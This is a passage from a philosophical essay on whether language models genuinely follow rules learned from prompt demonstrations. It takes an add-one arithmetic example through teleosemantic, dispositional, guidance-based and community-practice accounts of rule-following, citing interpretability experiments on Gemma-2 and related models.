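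Given the prompt about sums, Swamp LLM will answer exactly as the trained model does. If a forward pass can establish functions by itself, Swamp LLM has acquired one by the time it reaches the last equals sign, and answering 11 would be a mistake by its own standard. If it still has no standard at that point, the trained model's standard must come at least partly from its training.

The second answer looks better. In Swamp LLM, a process reduces the mismatch with the demonstrations, but there is nothing it is supposed to do. Likewise, a marble rolling down the side of a bowl loses height, but it makes no mistake if it gets stuck. In the trained model, reducing the mismatch is an inner objective because the outer loop of training favoured networks in which this process happened.

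The demonstrations still help set the standard. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, a founder of this approach to function, used the example of a chameleon, whose skin has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on. On an unusual patch of ground, the skin is supposed to take on a particular pattern, possibly one that no chameleon has ever had. Evolution gave the skin its general function, but the ground determines which pattern it should produce. Training could similarly give certain attention heads the function of carrying over whatever the demonstrations have in common. The two odd sums would then make "+ 1" what those heads are supposed to carry over, and a network that carried over nothing would have malfunctioned.

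This version of the argument is better than the original because it needs neither gradient descent nor any selection within the forward pass, and it explains how a model could have a standard for a rule that was absent from its training. It also suggests an experiment like the one Millière and Buckner describe for tracing a grammatical error to a misrepresentation. When a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers check whether its internal state wrongly encodes the subject as plural, change that state to singular and see whether the verb changes too. Similarly, when Gemma-2 answers 11, they could check whether the heads that normally carry "one more than expected" have carried "no difference", then correct them and see whether the answer changes. As Millière and Buckner say, such a test can support a diagnosis of misrepresentation only after a theory has supplied the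 standard of correctness.

The weak point is the general function. Pre-training rewards a network for predicting how a text continues, which often, but not always, means carrying over what the demonstrations have in common.

### Borrowed standards

Cojocariu rejects the whole approach. In the natural cases that made the theory plausible, selection depends on success in the world, as when a frog whose detectors miss flies goes hungry. A language model's training selects for adequate language instead. Human raters do know the world, but the model receives from them only a score for a piece of text, so its connection to the world depends on theirs. In one of Cojocariu's examples, settlers take a model to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon changes, because going outside there means lethal vacuum, while the model continues to recommend stepping outside for fresh air. Cojocariu adds that the criticism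 applies even more strongly to in-context learning, which takes place more clearly within language than either kind of training.

Coelho Mollo and Millière have a partial answer. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only through what others say, but their thoughts are still about uranium. A state can get its content through other people without depending on an interpreter to have content at all. Cojocariu would reply that people who learn about uranium from others already have direct dealings with the world, whereas a model has none.

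That dispute matters less for sums than for uranium, because an answer to "8 + 3 =" can be right or wrong by the add-one rule without anyone having contact with anything. Cojocariu also grants that training selects for something, which implies that some outputs fall short of it. The remaining objection is that the raters supplied the standard. A comment on the LessWrong dialogue makes a related point, that a purpose is a relation between an object and whatever optimized it, not a property of the object. That seems true, but it doesn't make the standard the user's. A heart's function also depends on its history, but it doesn't depend on what the person listening to it wants.

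### A prompt with slips

The prompt about sums cannot show which standard a model has, because a good predictor and a perfect follower of the add-one rule would both answer 12. The two would differ if some of the demonstrations contained slips. Suppose a prompt has twenty sums in the style of "1 + 3 = 5". Eighteen follow the add-one rule, and in the other two, placed at random, the writer forgot to add the one. The query is again "8 + 3 =".

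By the task rule, 12 is right and 11 is wrong, despite the two slips. A good predictor of the text should give 12 a probability of about 0.9 and 11 about 0.1, if it assumes that the writer will keep slipping at the same rate. Its average penalty (−log p, as in training) is then 0.33. Greater confidence in the right answer would make it a worse predictor. If it gave 12 a probability of 0.99, the average penalty would rise to 0.47, because the penalty for each slip would be much larger.

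If a program draws each answer at random according to these probabilities, a page of a hundred sums will contain about ten slips. These slips are errors under the rule, but they are also what one should expect when predicting how the page continues. A page with no slips would be suspicious, since a writer with this slip rate would produce such a page only about once in 38,000 attempts.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, provide a way of sorting this out. They argue that researchers often confuse three things that a model's probabilities might be meant to match, and they illustrate them with a coin that lands heads more often than tails. Applied to the twenty sums, their distinctions look like this:

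| What the output should match | With the coin | With the sums |
|---|---|---|
| How such texts continue | Heads as often as people write "heads" | 12 in 90% of cases, 11 in 10% |
| The best single response | Always heads | Always 12 |
| The chances of the events themselves | A report of how biased the coin is | A report that one answer in ten is a slip |

The second row is still a standard of prediction, though it may look like the add-one rule. Always guessing heads is the best policy for someone who wants to guess right as often as possible. With the sums, guessing the most likely answer agrees with the rule only because the slips are rare and follow no pattern. Suppose the writer forgets the extra one exactly when the units carry, so that the prompt includes "9 + 4 = 13" and "6 + 8 = 14" alongside the two original sums. The units in 8 + 3 also carry, so the best single guess is now 11,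 which is wrong by the add-one rule.

In that last prompt, the odd cases are no longer clearly mistakes. The demonstrations perfectly fit the rule "add one unless the units carry", so we can't tell from them whether the writer was following that rule correctly or making mistakes in applying the add-one rule.

Slips are also a problem for the idea that demonstrations define an objective. In the small model that predicts the ordinary sum plus b, suppose eighteen of the twenty demonstrations fit b = 1 and two fit b = 0. If the network minimizes squared error, the best value is b = 0.9, which makes 8 + 3 come to 11.9. If it minimizes absolute error, the best value is b = 1, and the slips have no effect. The same twenty sums therefore define different objectives depending on how the network measures error, which training determined before the prompt arrived. The difference doesn't appear with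 the two original sums, because both measures give b = 1.

### Base models and post-trained models

A base model's training rewards it for the first row of the table. If it reproduces the slips, it is doing what pre-training selected for, which takes priority over a subordinate function such as adding one. The deflationary argument is therefore largely right about base models when the prompt contains slips. The add-one rule can be part of how such a model predicts, and its adding can malfunction, but an 11 that reflects the writer's slip rate is not a malfunction.

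Post-training changes the aim. Wagner and Abend describe the model as estimating what some respondent would write, where the probability of a type of respondent f, given a prompt w, is

P(f | w) ∝ P(f) × P(w | f)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Post-training on preferences raises the starting probability P(f) of respondents who give good answers. Demonstrations favour respondents who would have written them, through the term P(w | f).

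The twenty sums show how these pull against each other. Take two respondents who both know the add-one rule, a careful one who slips once in a thousand sums and a careless one who slips once in ten. The two slips fit the careless respondent about 1,500 times better. The starting probabilities below are invented, to stand for a base model with no preference and a post-trained one that strongly expects care:

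| | Careful respondent at the start | Careful respondent after the prompt | Probability of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 0.07% | 90.0% |
| Post-trained model | 99.99% | 87% | 98.6% |

The post-trained model still gives 11 a little over 1% of the time, because post-training has outweighed the slips without removing their influence. Real post-training usually has a similar limit, because developers add a penalty for moving too far from the base model's probabilities.

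The difference between the two kinds of model is not absolute. Wagner and Abend point out that the form of the prompt also matters. "The keys to the cabinet" is a fragment to continue, while "What word is most likely to come next?" is a question to answer, and people who write answers to questions are usually trying to get them right. Even a base model might therefore put more probability on 12 if the prompt presented the sums as an exam with marked answers. Conversely, a user can ask a chatbot to continue a careless pupil's homework realistically. An occasional 11 would then be helpful, and post-training for helpfulness would reward it.

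Wagner and Abend's analysis is theoretical, but the experiments with false labels are consistent with it. In tests by Wei and colleagues, instruction-tuned models followed reversed demonstrations less often than base models did. A defender of the deflationary argument could still say that both rows of the last table describe a predictor, and that post-training has only changed whose writing it predicts. That describes the probabilities correctly but leaves out why the post-trained model has them. There was no existing text by a careful respondent for the model to match, and training kept the internal states that produce 12 because people preferred the answers those states led to.

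The probabilities alone are not enough to choose between these descriptions. In another of Coelho Mollo and Millière's thought experiments, one model goes through pre-training and post-training, while a second goes through only pre-training and ends up, by luck, with exactly the same weights. In their view, the second model lacks whatever functions post-training gave the first. About once in seventy times, both would answer 11 to the prompt with slips, by the same internal steps. If the first model's post-training rewarded doing the user's task, its 11 is a failure by its own standard. The second model's 11 is not a failure of that kind, so one would have to look up their training histories to find out which had made a mistake.

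## Accounts on which a single system can follow a rule

Even if training determines which of a model's answers are errors, that may not be enough for the model to follow a rule. The philosopher Pettit observes in *Pettit's Wittgenstein* that the question of what makes a representation wrong arises for any simple animal or robot. Following a rule also requires something that guides the agent towards the right answer. Philosophers who look for this guide within the individual have variously proposed a disposition, an inner representation of the rule, an ability to catch one's own mistakes, and a sense that an answer fits what came before.

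### Being disposed to go on in a certain way

On the simplest account, a model follows the add-one rule if it is disposed to answer every query of the form "a + b =" with a + b + 1. A disposition is a tendency to behave a certain way in suitable circumstances, as a fragile glass tends to break when struck. This gives a quick reply to the sceptic who suggests that the model is following the bent rule, on which the answer is 5 once either number reaches 57. The model is following the add-one rule if it would answer 126 to "68 + 57 =" and the bent rule if it would answer 5, even if nobody ever asks it that question.

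Dispositions are easier to measure in models than in people. A person who works through a thousand sums gets tired and remembers the earlier ones. With a model, a researcher can place the same demonstrations before each of a thousand queries, using a fresh prompt each time, so the network always starts from the same state. By this standard, Llama-3 and Phi-4 did well with eight demonstrations in the tests by Ye and colleagues.

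Kripke objected that dispositions are finite, that they include dispositions to make mistakes, and that they concern what someone will do, whereas a rule concerns what they should do. On the first objection, addition covers numbers of any size, but some numbers are so long that a person would die before adding them, so the sceptic can describe a rule that departs from addition only for those numbers. The same problem arises for models, since if a model can take in a million tokens, with three digits to a token, nobody can give it a number of more than three million digits. Its dispositions then fit both the add-one rule and a rule that differs from it only for longer numbers.

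The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an exchange between Simon Blackburn and Paul Boghossian about whether people can have dispositions concerning numbers too long for them to add. Blackburn argued that a glass on earth is disposed to break if struck near Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before it got there, so human dispositions might also extend to cases that will never arise. Boghossian answered that it could be the same glass in both places, whereas someone who could add such long numbers would need a brain the size of the universe. A person with that brain could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't mean the person has the potential to become world champion without it.

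Boghossian's answer is less convincing for a system that can write things down. Column addition needs only 200 different steps, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. The add-one rule uses the same steps, with a 1 carried into the first column. A network disposed to do each step correctly, and able to look at one column at a time, would not need to be larger to add longer numbers. One has to describe these steps as things the network does, because "using a procedure" would already be following a rule. In practice, models are less reliable, as Barman and colleagues found when they had Qwen3-32B add long numbers digit by digit.

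### Separating mistakes from the rule

Errors are a more serious problem for the dispositional account. The encyclopedia's example is someone who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If this person's dispositions determine what they mean by "+", they mean a function for which 28 is correct, and they have made no mistake. Similarly, Gemma-2 got most single-digit add-one sums wrong after four demonstrations, but on the simple account it made no mistakes, because it was following whatever function fit its answers.

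Jared Warren, in a 2020 defence of the dispositional account, counts only dispositions that are general and stable in normal situations, where nothing interferes with the system's functioning. For a person, this excludes drunkenness and exhaustion, and for a model it might exclude a garbled prompt or attention heads that a researcher has switched off. A disposition is general if it shows in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. On this account, Gemma-2 with four demonstrations does not follow the add-one rule, while Llama-3 with eight may well.

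What stability requires is less clear. Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, takes it to mean that checking again produces the same answer. On the encyclopedia's account, it means that the share of wrong answers approaches zero as the person answers more queries. The two readings have different implications for the models that Baeumel found look only one digit ahead for a carry. Such a model will answer 302 instead of 402 to 147 + 255 however often one asks. On Reiland's reading, the model could still have a general disposition to add, which would make 302 a mistake. The encyclopedia's reading rules this out because the model's error rate never falls.

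Critics argue that Warren's definition assumes what it is supposed to explain. Suppose a model answers 12 to "8 + 3 =" in a normal situation. It may be applying the add-one rule correctly or misapplying another rule. Excluding the other rules apparently requires defining a normal situation as one in which the model is following the add-one rule.

Andrea Guardo, whose objection Reiland also discusses, asks why the rule should be determined by the dispositions without mistakes rather than by the wider set that includes them. This choice arises in practice with a language model, because the same network may make far more mistakes when a program draws tokens at random than when it always takes the most probable one. Nothing in the network makes either setting the normal one. Appealing to what training selected the network to do could settle the choice, but the standard of correctness would then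 come from the network's function rather than its dispositions.

Even a perfect disposition might not amount to following a rule. Reiland argues that dispositions determine what speakers will do but cannot guide them, or make an answer reasonable from their own point of view. This objection applies to deliberate activities such as using language, but not to theories of what an inner state represents, because much mental representation is not deliberate. A dispositional account could therefore be right about what a state inside Gemma-2 represents without showing that Gemma-2 follows a rule.

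### Being guided by a representation of the rule

The philosopher W. V. Quine held that a rule guides behaviour, rather than merely fitting it, only if the rule helps cause the behaviour. He also required that the person be able to state the rule, which most speakers can't do for the grammar of their own language.

Accounts of tacit knowledge drop that requirement and look at how a person's abilities are connected. Gareth Evans considered a language with ten names and ten predicates that combine into a hundred sentences. A speaker might have learned each sentence separately, or might have one inner state for each word. If a speaker who loses one name stops understanding all ten sentences containing it at once, the speaker probably has a state for that name. A person can also be guided by a rule without thinking about it. Yamada counts a woman as guided by a rule when she puts her change into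 a jar out of habit.

The evidence from Gemma-2 meets a condition of this kind. Ye and colleagues could remove the "+ 1" from all its answers at once, so the "+ 1" must have had a common cause, which the demonstrations had produced. Function vectors support a similar conclusion for other tasks. If guidance means only that an internal state encodes the rule and causes the answers, experiments have found guidance in in-context learning, though so far only for simple rules.

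Boghossian's account is more demanding. The agent must accept the rule, and its actions can then be correct or incorrect relative to it. Accepting the rule must both explain what the agent does and make it reasonable from the agent's point of view. The experiment on Gemma-2 bears mainly on the requirement of explanation. Acceptance is harder to establish, because a model could represent a rule without adopting it. For example, if a pupil always adds one, a teacher marking the homework may represent that rule to predict the pupil's next answer without accepting the rule.

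In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish belief from other representations in a similar way. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is the head chef at a French restaurant. They argue that even an accurate internal representation of the world is not a belief in a model trained only to predict text, but that fine-tuning for truthfulness can turn such representations into beliefs.

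Accepting a rule is more like having an intention than a belief, and Hofweber and colleagues leave intentions aside. But one can extend their argument. Post-training that rewards doing the user's task might turn a state that represents "the writer of this page adds one" into one that amounts to "add one here". The experiment on Gemma-2 would not distinguish these states, since changing either would change the answer.

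### Boghossian's regress

Suppose that the model does accept the add-one rule. It still has to get from the rule to the answer 12, and Boghossian argues that this step leads to a regress. Reiland illustrates it with the rule of answering every email as soon as it arrives. To act on this rule, one has to notice that an email has just arrived and conclude that one should answer it. For the prompt about sums, the reasoning would be:

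1. For any numbers a and b, answer "a + b =" with a + b + 1.
2. This query is "8 + 3 =".
3. So answer 8 + 3 + 1.

Reaching line 3 takes an inference. If making an inference means following a rule of inference, nobody could ever reach 12, because applying that rule would take another inference, and so on.

The regress depends on three assumptions: accepting a rule is a state with content, such as an intention; following a rule requires inference; and inference requires following a rule. Boghossian considers replacing the intention with a disposition, but a disposition wouldn't make the action reasonable. A state below the level of conscious thought would bring back the problems of finiteness and error. Crispin Wright suggests that people can infer without following a rule of inference. Alexander Miller suggests that someone with the right training goes straight from the rule to the answer,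 but he explains that training by appeal to a shared practice.

Inside Gemma-2, the regress does not start, because no component consults a further rule about how to add the extra 1. But as Boghossian predicted, avoiding the regress this way leaves another problem, because the mechanism by itself does not determine which of its outputs are mistakes. Writing out the reasoning does not remove the need to act without a further rule, since a model that writes lines 1 and 2 still has to produce line 3 without written instructions for doing so. People also have to act on a rule at some point without consulting another one, so the regress gives no reason to deny rule-following to models in particular.

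### Extending examples and catching one's own mistakes

In his 1990 paper *The Reality of Rule-Following*, Pettit first set out an account based on examples. He accepts the sceptic's point that any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules. But he argues that the examples can exemplify one rule *for a particular agent*, because they give that agent an inclination to go on in a certain way. The two odd sums exemplify the add-one rule, and not the bent rule, for anyone inclined to answer 126 to "68 + 57 =".

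An agent that had only an inclination could never be wrong, because whatever it was inclined to answer would be right. Pettit therefore requires that the agent be able to treat some of its own responses as mistaken. If it answers the same question with 12 today and 13 tomorrow, it must assume that at least one answer is wrong and look for what interfered, such as haste. The rule it is following is the one its inclination fits when nothing interferes. Its answers can also conflict with other people's, and joint action and teaching are central to Pettit's later *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*.

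This checking need not be constant. In one of Pettit's examples, someone judges out of habit that they are eating a tomato, but it tastes spicy. The taste raises a "red flag", so they look more carefully and decide it is a pepper. Pettit calls this standby control. People who rely on habit still follow the rule if a red flag would make them think again.

To meet this condition, a model would have to notice without help that one of its answers does not fit the demonstrations, correct it, and leave its right answers alone. Suppose it has answered ten add-one sums in one conversation but gave the ordinary sum for one of them. One could ask it to do ten more and see whether it goes back and corrects that answer.

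The tests by Ye and colleagues show the inclination, but they measured single answers, not whether a model goes back and corrects one. Some other behaviour comes closer to such correction. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for longer about film reviews when most were mislabelled, which is a little like responding to a red flag, but the errors were in the demonstrations, not in its own answers. In the tests by Qiu and colleagues, GPT-4 revised its rules rather than its answers. The ARC system that keeps files of confirmed and rejected rules rejects its own guesses, but it learns that they are wrong from the game's response.

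Pettit's full condition also requires the agent to be conscious of the rule as something to get right, and to be able to reduce its chance of error by making an effort. A model that caught its own mistakes would have some control over whether it conformed to the rule, but showing that this control was conscious would take a further argument.

### Taking an answer to fit

*Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (Ginsborg, 2011) describes a child who has learned to count by twos by copying other people. After 40 the child says 42, without realizing that each number is two more than the last. If someone suggests 43 instead, the child is puzzled and insists that 42 comes next. The child takes 42 to be appropriate to the numbers before it but does not derive this from a rule. Ginsborg calls this kind of appropriateness primitive normativity.

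A parrot and a child can both learn to say "green" when they see green things. Both have a natural tendency to go on from their training in one way rather than another, and this explains what they say, but only the child takes the response to be appropriate. On Ginsborg's account, to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to answer with the sum and, in doing so, to take each answer to be appropriate to the earlier uses of "+". Someone who forgets to carry and answers 115 to 68 + 57 has made a mistake, because they were disposed to regard 125 as appropriate.

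A model would meet the corresponding condition if it were disposed to answer 12 and took 12 to fit the two demonstrations. It could do so even though a user wrote the demonstrations, since the child also learned the series from others. But which answer fits depends on which earlier uses count, because 12 fits the two sums in the prompt and 11 fits the countless sums in the training data. The prompt seems to be the relevant context if the question is what the demonstrations require, but a model that answered 11 might be responding appropriately to its training data.

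A high probability for 12 is not enough, because it measures only how strongly the network tends to produce 12, and a parrot's tendency can be strong too. Finding the "+ 1" inside Gemma-2 is not enough either. Ginsborg accepts that a hidden representation of a rule might explain why the child says 42. But the child has no access to that representation, so the child's sense that 42 is appropriate cannot be based on it.

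Better evidence would be a judgement of whether an answer fits that could differ from the model's tendency to give that answer. A researcher could make the program insert 11 as the answer and see whether the model treats it as out of place. Or the researcher could wait for the model to answer 12, suggest 11, and see whether the model keeps to 12, as the child did. These tests would still be hard to interpret in a chatbot, which may have learned from people's conversations to defend its answers, much as Claude learned to describe carrying digits.

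On Ginsborg's account, if a model that follows the bent rule answers 5 to "68 + 57 =" and takes 5 to be appropriate, then 5 is correct given what the model means by "+". But the answer that fits the demonstrations in the primitive sense is still 126. When two people disagree about what fits, Ginsborg relies on the ordinary intuition that one continuation is appropriate and the other is not, without a neutral principle to support it. That may be reasonable between people who nearly all share the intuition, but it is less persuasive for judging a system that learned in a very different way.

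Miller (2019), in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity*, argues that Ginsborg does not solve the problem of finiteness and wrongly denies that understanding a word guides its use. Reiland adds that people can misuse words on purpose, for example by calling a table an artwork to deceive someone. The speaker is neither responding as usual nor taking the response to be appropriate, but the word keeps its meaning. A model that answers 13 because the user asked for a wrong answer raises the same difficulty, since it might have to work out the correct answer, 12, to avoid giving it.

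### How the evidence compares

Experiments support these accounts to very different degrees when the model learns the rule from a prompt:

| Account | What would meet its condition | Evidence from prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | Right answers across a wide range of queries in normal conditions | Good for the better models on short sums, but it leaves the problem of error |
| Guidance as a cause | Changing an internal state changes the answers to match | Good for the "+ 1" in Gemma-2 |
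| Guidance as acceptance (Boghossian) | A sign that the model has adopted the rule, not just attributed it to the writer | Not shown |
| Pettit | The model extends the examples and corrects its own slips without help | Extension shown, self-correction not |
| Ginsborg | The model takes an answer to fit, over and above its tendency to give it | Not shown |

Capability tests alone are unlikely to fill the gaps. A stronger model may get every sum right and so satisfy a dispositional account more fully, but researchers then have fewer chances to see whether it would treat a wrong answer as a mistake.

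### Can a rule last only as long as a prompt?

When a conversation ends, the weights are the same as before, and the model keeps nothing of the add-one rule unless a program has saved some text. The model may therefore seem to have the rule too briefly for it to count as a standing disposition or intention. Ginsborg's discussion of the parrot helps here because it separates two levels of disposition. Training gives the parrot a disposition to say "green" when it sees green things. The parrot also has an innate second-order disposition to respond to such training by tracking the colour rather than some other feature of the objects.

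In a language model, the weights provide the second-order disposition to continue demonstrations in certain ways, and this disposition lasts as long as the weights do. The disposition to add one arises from the demonstrations and lasts only while they remain in the text.

Dispositions and intentions can both be short-lived. An iron bar is easy to bend while it is hot, even though it stiffens as it cools. Someone who agrees to count aces as low for one hand of cards is following that rule, even if they forget it straight afterwards. The state that the demonstrations produce also lasts longer than a single answer, because the demonstrations stay in the text and, for each new token, the network either recomputes the same vectors for them or reuses stored ones.

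The accounts differ in how much time they require. A disposition or a causal state can exist during a single answer. Pettit's account requires an ability to respond to conflicts between answers. A model could have this ability in a short conversation if it would have detected a conflict had the conversation continued. The lack of memory matters more between conversations. If a model answers 12 in one and 13 in another, it cannot detect the conflict unless both answers are in the same prompt. Saved notes can supply them, much as a diary helps a person with a poor memory.

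### Weights, run or character

"The model" can refer to several things, which do not meet these conditions equally well. The weights do nothing until a program uses them, and one set of weights can serve thousands of conversations at once. Demonstrations in one conversation might add one while those in another add two. If the weights followed the rule in each prompt, they would be following incompatible rules for "+" at the same time. It makes more sense to attribute the second-order disposition to the weights and look for the add-one rule in a particular run.

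A run can be a single forward pass, which produces one token, or the whole series of passes that produces a conversation. The mechanism in Gemma-2 can add one in a single pass. Revisiting a wrong answer takes a longer run, because the answer has to be in the text before the network can respond to it. Pettit's condition therefore applies more naturally to a conversation than to a single pass.

The assistant character, the "I" in a chatbot's replies, seems to be the best candidate for the accounts of Pettit and Ginsborg, because it is the assistant who apologizes for an answer or insists that 12 comes next. But characters can do things in a text that nobody does in reality, as when a novelist invents a pupil who follows the add-one rule. Unlike the invented pupil, the assistant gives answers that can affect what it does next in a real conversation. Whether it really follows the rule still depends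 on the network's states during the run, since nothing else produces its answers. A base model given only the three sums may produce no character, unless one counts an imagined writer of the page.

The same output can be a mistake for one of these candidates but not for another. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish between a toaster, to which norms of rationality do not apply, and a person with contradictory beliefs, who fails to meet them. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a pupil who is learning the add-one rule but often forgets the extra one, and the chatbot answers 11 to "8 + 3 =". The fictional pupil has broken the rule, but the assistant has not made a mistake, because it did what the user asked. The weights, considered apart from any prompt, are more like the toaster, because there is no add-one rule for them to break.

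## Accounts on which following a rule takes a shared practice

Some philosophers hold that nothing a system could have by itself, such as dispositions, inner representations or a sense of what fits, can make 12 right and 11 wrong. They argue that answers are correct or incorrect only where people train and correct one another and answer for what they say. On this view, even a complete map of Gemma-2's workings would leave out what matters most, the model's relation to the people who use it.

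### Signposts and customs

The idea goes back to sections 198 to 202 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. In section 198, Wittgenstein compares a rule to a signpost in reply to the paradox that any action fits a rule on some interpretation. The board alone doesn't settle whether to walk towards its pointed end or away from it, and a written explanation would only give the walker more to interpret. People can follow signposts because they have learned to react to them in a particular way, and because there is "a regular use of sign-posts, a custom".

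In section 201, Wittgenstein concludes that a person can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this grasp by obeying or breaking the rule in actual cases. He adds in section 202 that thinking one is obeying a rule is different from obeying it, and that this difference would disappear if someone could follow a rule "privately". *Asymmetric Communication* describes his example of a person who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain private sensation returns. Nobody, including the writer, can check whether today's sensation is the same one, so nothing separates a correct entry from one that only seems correct.

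In section 199 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein denies that a rule could have been followed by only one person on only one occasion. His claim doesn't exclude the add-one rule for "+", even though that rule may never have occurred outside a single prompt. Adding numbers and continuing a pattern from examples are old customs, and someone who knows them can follow a new rule the first time.

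Interpreters dispute whether a custom in this sense needs several people. Norman Malcolm thought it did, but Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker held that it needs only regular use over time, which a lifelong castaway could have. On their reading, a model would not need fellow speakers to follow a rule.

They also dispute how central rules are to Wittgenstein's account of meaning. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss argue that in his later work he saw only an analogy between meaning and rules. In *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, Child (2024) defends the usual reading, on which using a word means following rules for its use. He points out that in section 198 Wittgenstein rejects the idea that a rule needs an interpretation before it can determine anything, not the idea that rules determine meaning. The question about the prompt remains, because "add the two numbers,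 then add one" is a rule whether or not all meaning depends on rules.

Child holds that following a rule means using it as a rule. In an example he takes from Wittgenstein, a statute book and a work of anthropology both describe how a people deals with thieves. A judge uses the statute book to decide a sentence, not to find out what judges usually do. A chess player who can't list the rules may still use them as rules, for example by objecting that "you can't move the bishop like that". But a parrot or a machine that produces 1,000 and then 1,002 has no sense that 1,004 would be wrong.

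For the prompt about sums, this is the difference between adopting the add-one rule and attributing it to the writer. The contrast doesn't help determine which one a model is doing. Child stipulates that his machine has no sense of right and wrong continuations, so his example is not an argument about language models.

### Kripke's sceptical solution

Kripke's own answer to the plus and quus problem is more radical. He accepts that no fact about the woman makes it true that she means plus, and asks instead when people are justified in saying that she does and what use it is to them. A teacher says that a child can add once the child's answers agree with the teacher's often enough and are never bizarre in simple cases. The community then treats the child as someone who adds and can rely on the child's answers, as a grocer relies on customers to count apples the same way the grocer does. As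 Pettit summarizes the view, calling someone a rule-follower expresses approval of them for conforming to the community's habits, rather than reporting that they are really controlling their answers to fit a rule.

This solution makes it surprisingly easy to count language models as rule-followers. After eight demonstrations, Llama-3 and Phi-4 gave the answer the add-one rule requires on nearly every sum, so a user would have the usual grounds for saying that they were following it. Kripke allowed that we can say the same of Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, if he passes our tests, and that in saying so we take him into our community. There seems to be no reason we couldn't do this with a model.

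But if saying that someone follows a rule states no fact about them, then saying it of a model states no fact about the model either, and there is no longer any point in asking whether 11 is an error by the model's own standard or only by ours. Another familiar objection to the solution is that a community's habits are as finite as one person's. If nobody has yet added larger numbers, the community's past sums fit quus as well as plus, so agreement alone does not determine which answer to the next sum is correct.

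### Trained into a pattern

Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher who was working on language games before the *Investigations* appeared, was interested in how people come to follow rules. In his sense, rule-obeying behaviour means having a rule in mind and acting with the intention of satisfying it. If children learned their first language this way, they would already need a language in which to think about its rules. But a child's speech also differs from a bee's dance, which fits a complex pattern that no bee has learned from others.

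Sellars therefore described *pattern-governed* behaviour, which learners acquire because people who already know the rules encourage behaviour that fits them and discourage behaviour that doesn't. A child can learn to go from "it has been raining" to "the streets are wet" before she can think about rules of inference.

He also distinguished rules about what ought to be from rules about what someone ought to do. Clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour, but the duty to make them do so belongs to whoever looks after the clock, not to the clock itself. Similarly, a child ought to call red things red, and the parents ought to bring this about. Unlike the clock, the child eventually learns to think about such rules and teach them to others.

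Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, apply this to chatbots. (They say that the learners apply the rules of action, whereas in Sellars the trainers act on them.) They accept that a chatbot's behaviour is pattern-governed, with a learning algorithm in the role of the community. They are less sure that a chatbot follows rules even implicitly, meaning without knowing that it does.

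They turn here to Paul Horwich, who explains a word's meaning by an idealized law about its use. Like the laws of an ideal gas, this law describes what would happen if nothing interfered. A speaker follows the rule implicitly if their use of the word comes from the same law as the community's. Horwich also considered requiring self-correction, meaning that the speaker sometimes acts "against one's initial inclinations", but doubted that it was necessary.

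Janović and Babič think that a chatbot may well satisfy the first condition but has little capacity for the second, because it revises an answer only when a user prompts it to. This claim is too strong for current systems; the ARC system described earlier, for example, rejects its own guesses during a game. They also point out that a chatbot has no sensors or limbs to connect words with things. This hardly matters for the prompt about sums, because the task's input and output are both text.

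Horwich's law summarizes how a whole community uses "+", and by that standard the answer to "8 + 3 =" is 11. Two odd sums in one user's prompt don't change the community's use. If a practice makes 12 correct, it has to be a much smaller one, between the user and the model.

### Commitments and entitlements

Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas, gives the most detailed account of what such a practice involves. Brandom (2018) says in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* that a speaker who makes a claim undertakes a commitment, and that others may always ask whether the speaker is entitled to it. Understanding the claim means knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would justify it and what it rules out.

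Suppose a pupil answers 12 to the prompt about sums. Under the add-one rule, this commits her to answering 13 to "9 + 3 =". The two demonstrations entitle her to answer 12, and that answer is incompatible with also answering 11. If someone challenges her, she has to defend the answer or withdraw it. People keep track of all this for one another, which Brandom calls *scorekeeping*.

He contrasts his account with "regularism", the view that following a rule is just behaving regularly. The bent rule is a problem for regularism because an answer that breaks one regularity will fit another. Regularity alone therefore never makes an answer a mistake, and an answer is a mistake only if someone treats it as wrong.

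"LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" applies this criticism to language models. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, summarizes and endorses its argument. Children learn to speak among people who treat them as answerable for what they say, whereas a language model learns which tokens tend to follow which, and feedback from human raters only adjusts those statistics. The model's outputs therefore conform to patterns of good inference, but the model isn't following rules of inference. Its apparent assertions are simulations, which Sambrotta calls "degenerate speech acts" because they have the form of assertions but no speaker who is committed to them.

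The argument is weakest where it relies on how models work. One could also describe a child's learning as changes in the strength of connections between brain cells, but nobody would conclude that the child learned only about connections. If Brandom is right that commitments depend on how people treat one another, a model's statistical mechanism can't exclude it from having commitments. Models also learn more than which tokens occur together, since Gemma-2 works out a sum and then adds one to it. The stronger part of the argument is about the model's standing, meaning whether anybody holds the model, rather than its makers or users, to what it outputs.

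*Asymmetric Communication* treats the question as entirely one of standing, meaning the position a system occupies among those who hold one another to account. It argues that in any exchange between a person and a model, only the person enforces correctness, only people are accountable for what follows, and an output counts for something only if a person takes it up. On this view, an output can be wrong, but the model has made no commitment that would make the error its own mistake. Better performance would not change this, because standing does not depend on how a system behaves.

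The paper applies the same reasoning to groups of models. It cites Ashery and colleagues, who found that conventions emerged among models that interacted with one another. According to the paper, these conventions are stable patterns that become norms only if people treat them as norms. The paper is right that a convention alone is not enough, since birds in a flock also match one another's movements. But it doesn't explain why it must be people who treat the patterns as norms. If the models challenged deviations, asked for reasons and sometimes accepted them, excluding them on Brandom's account would take a further argument.

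### When the user corrects the answer

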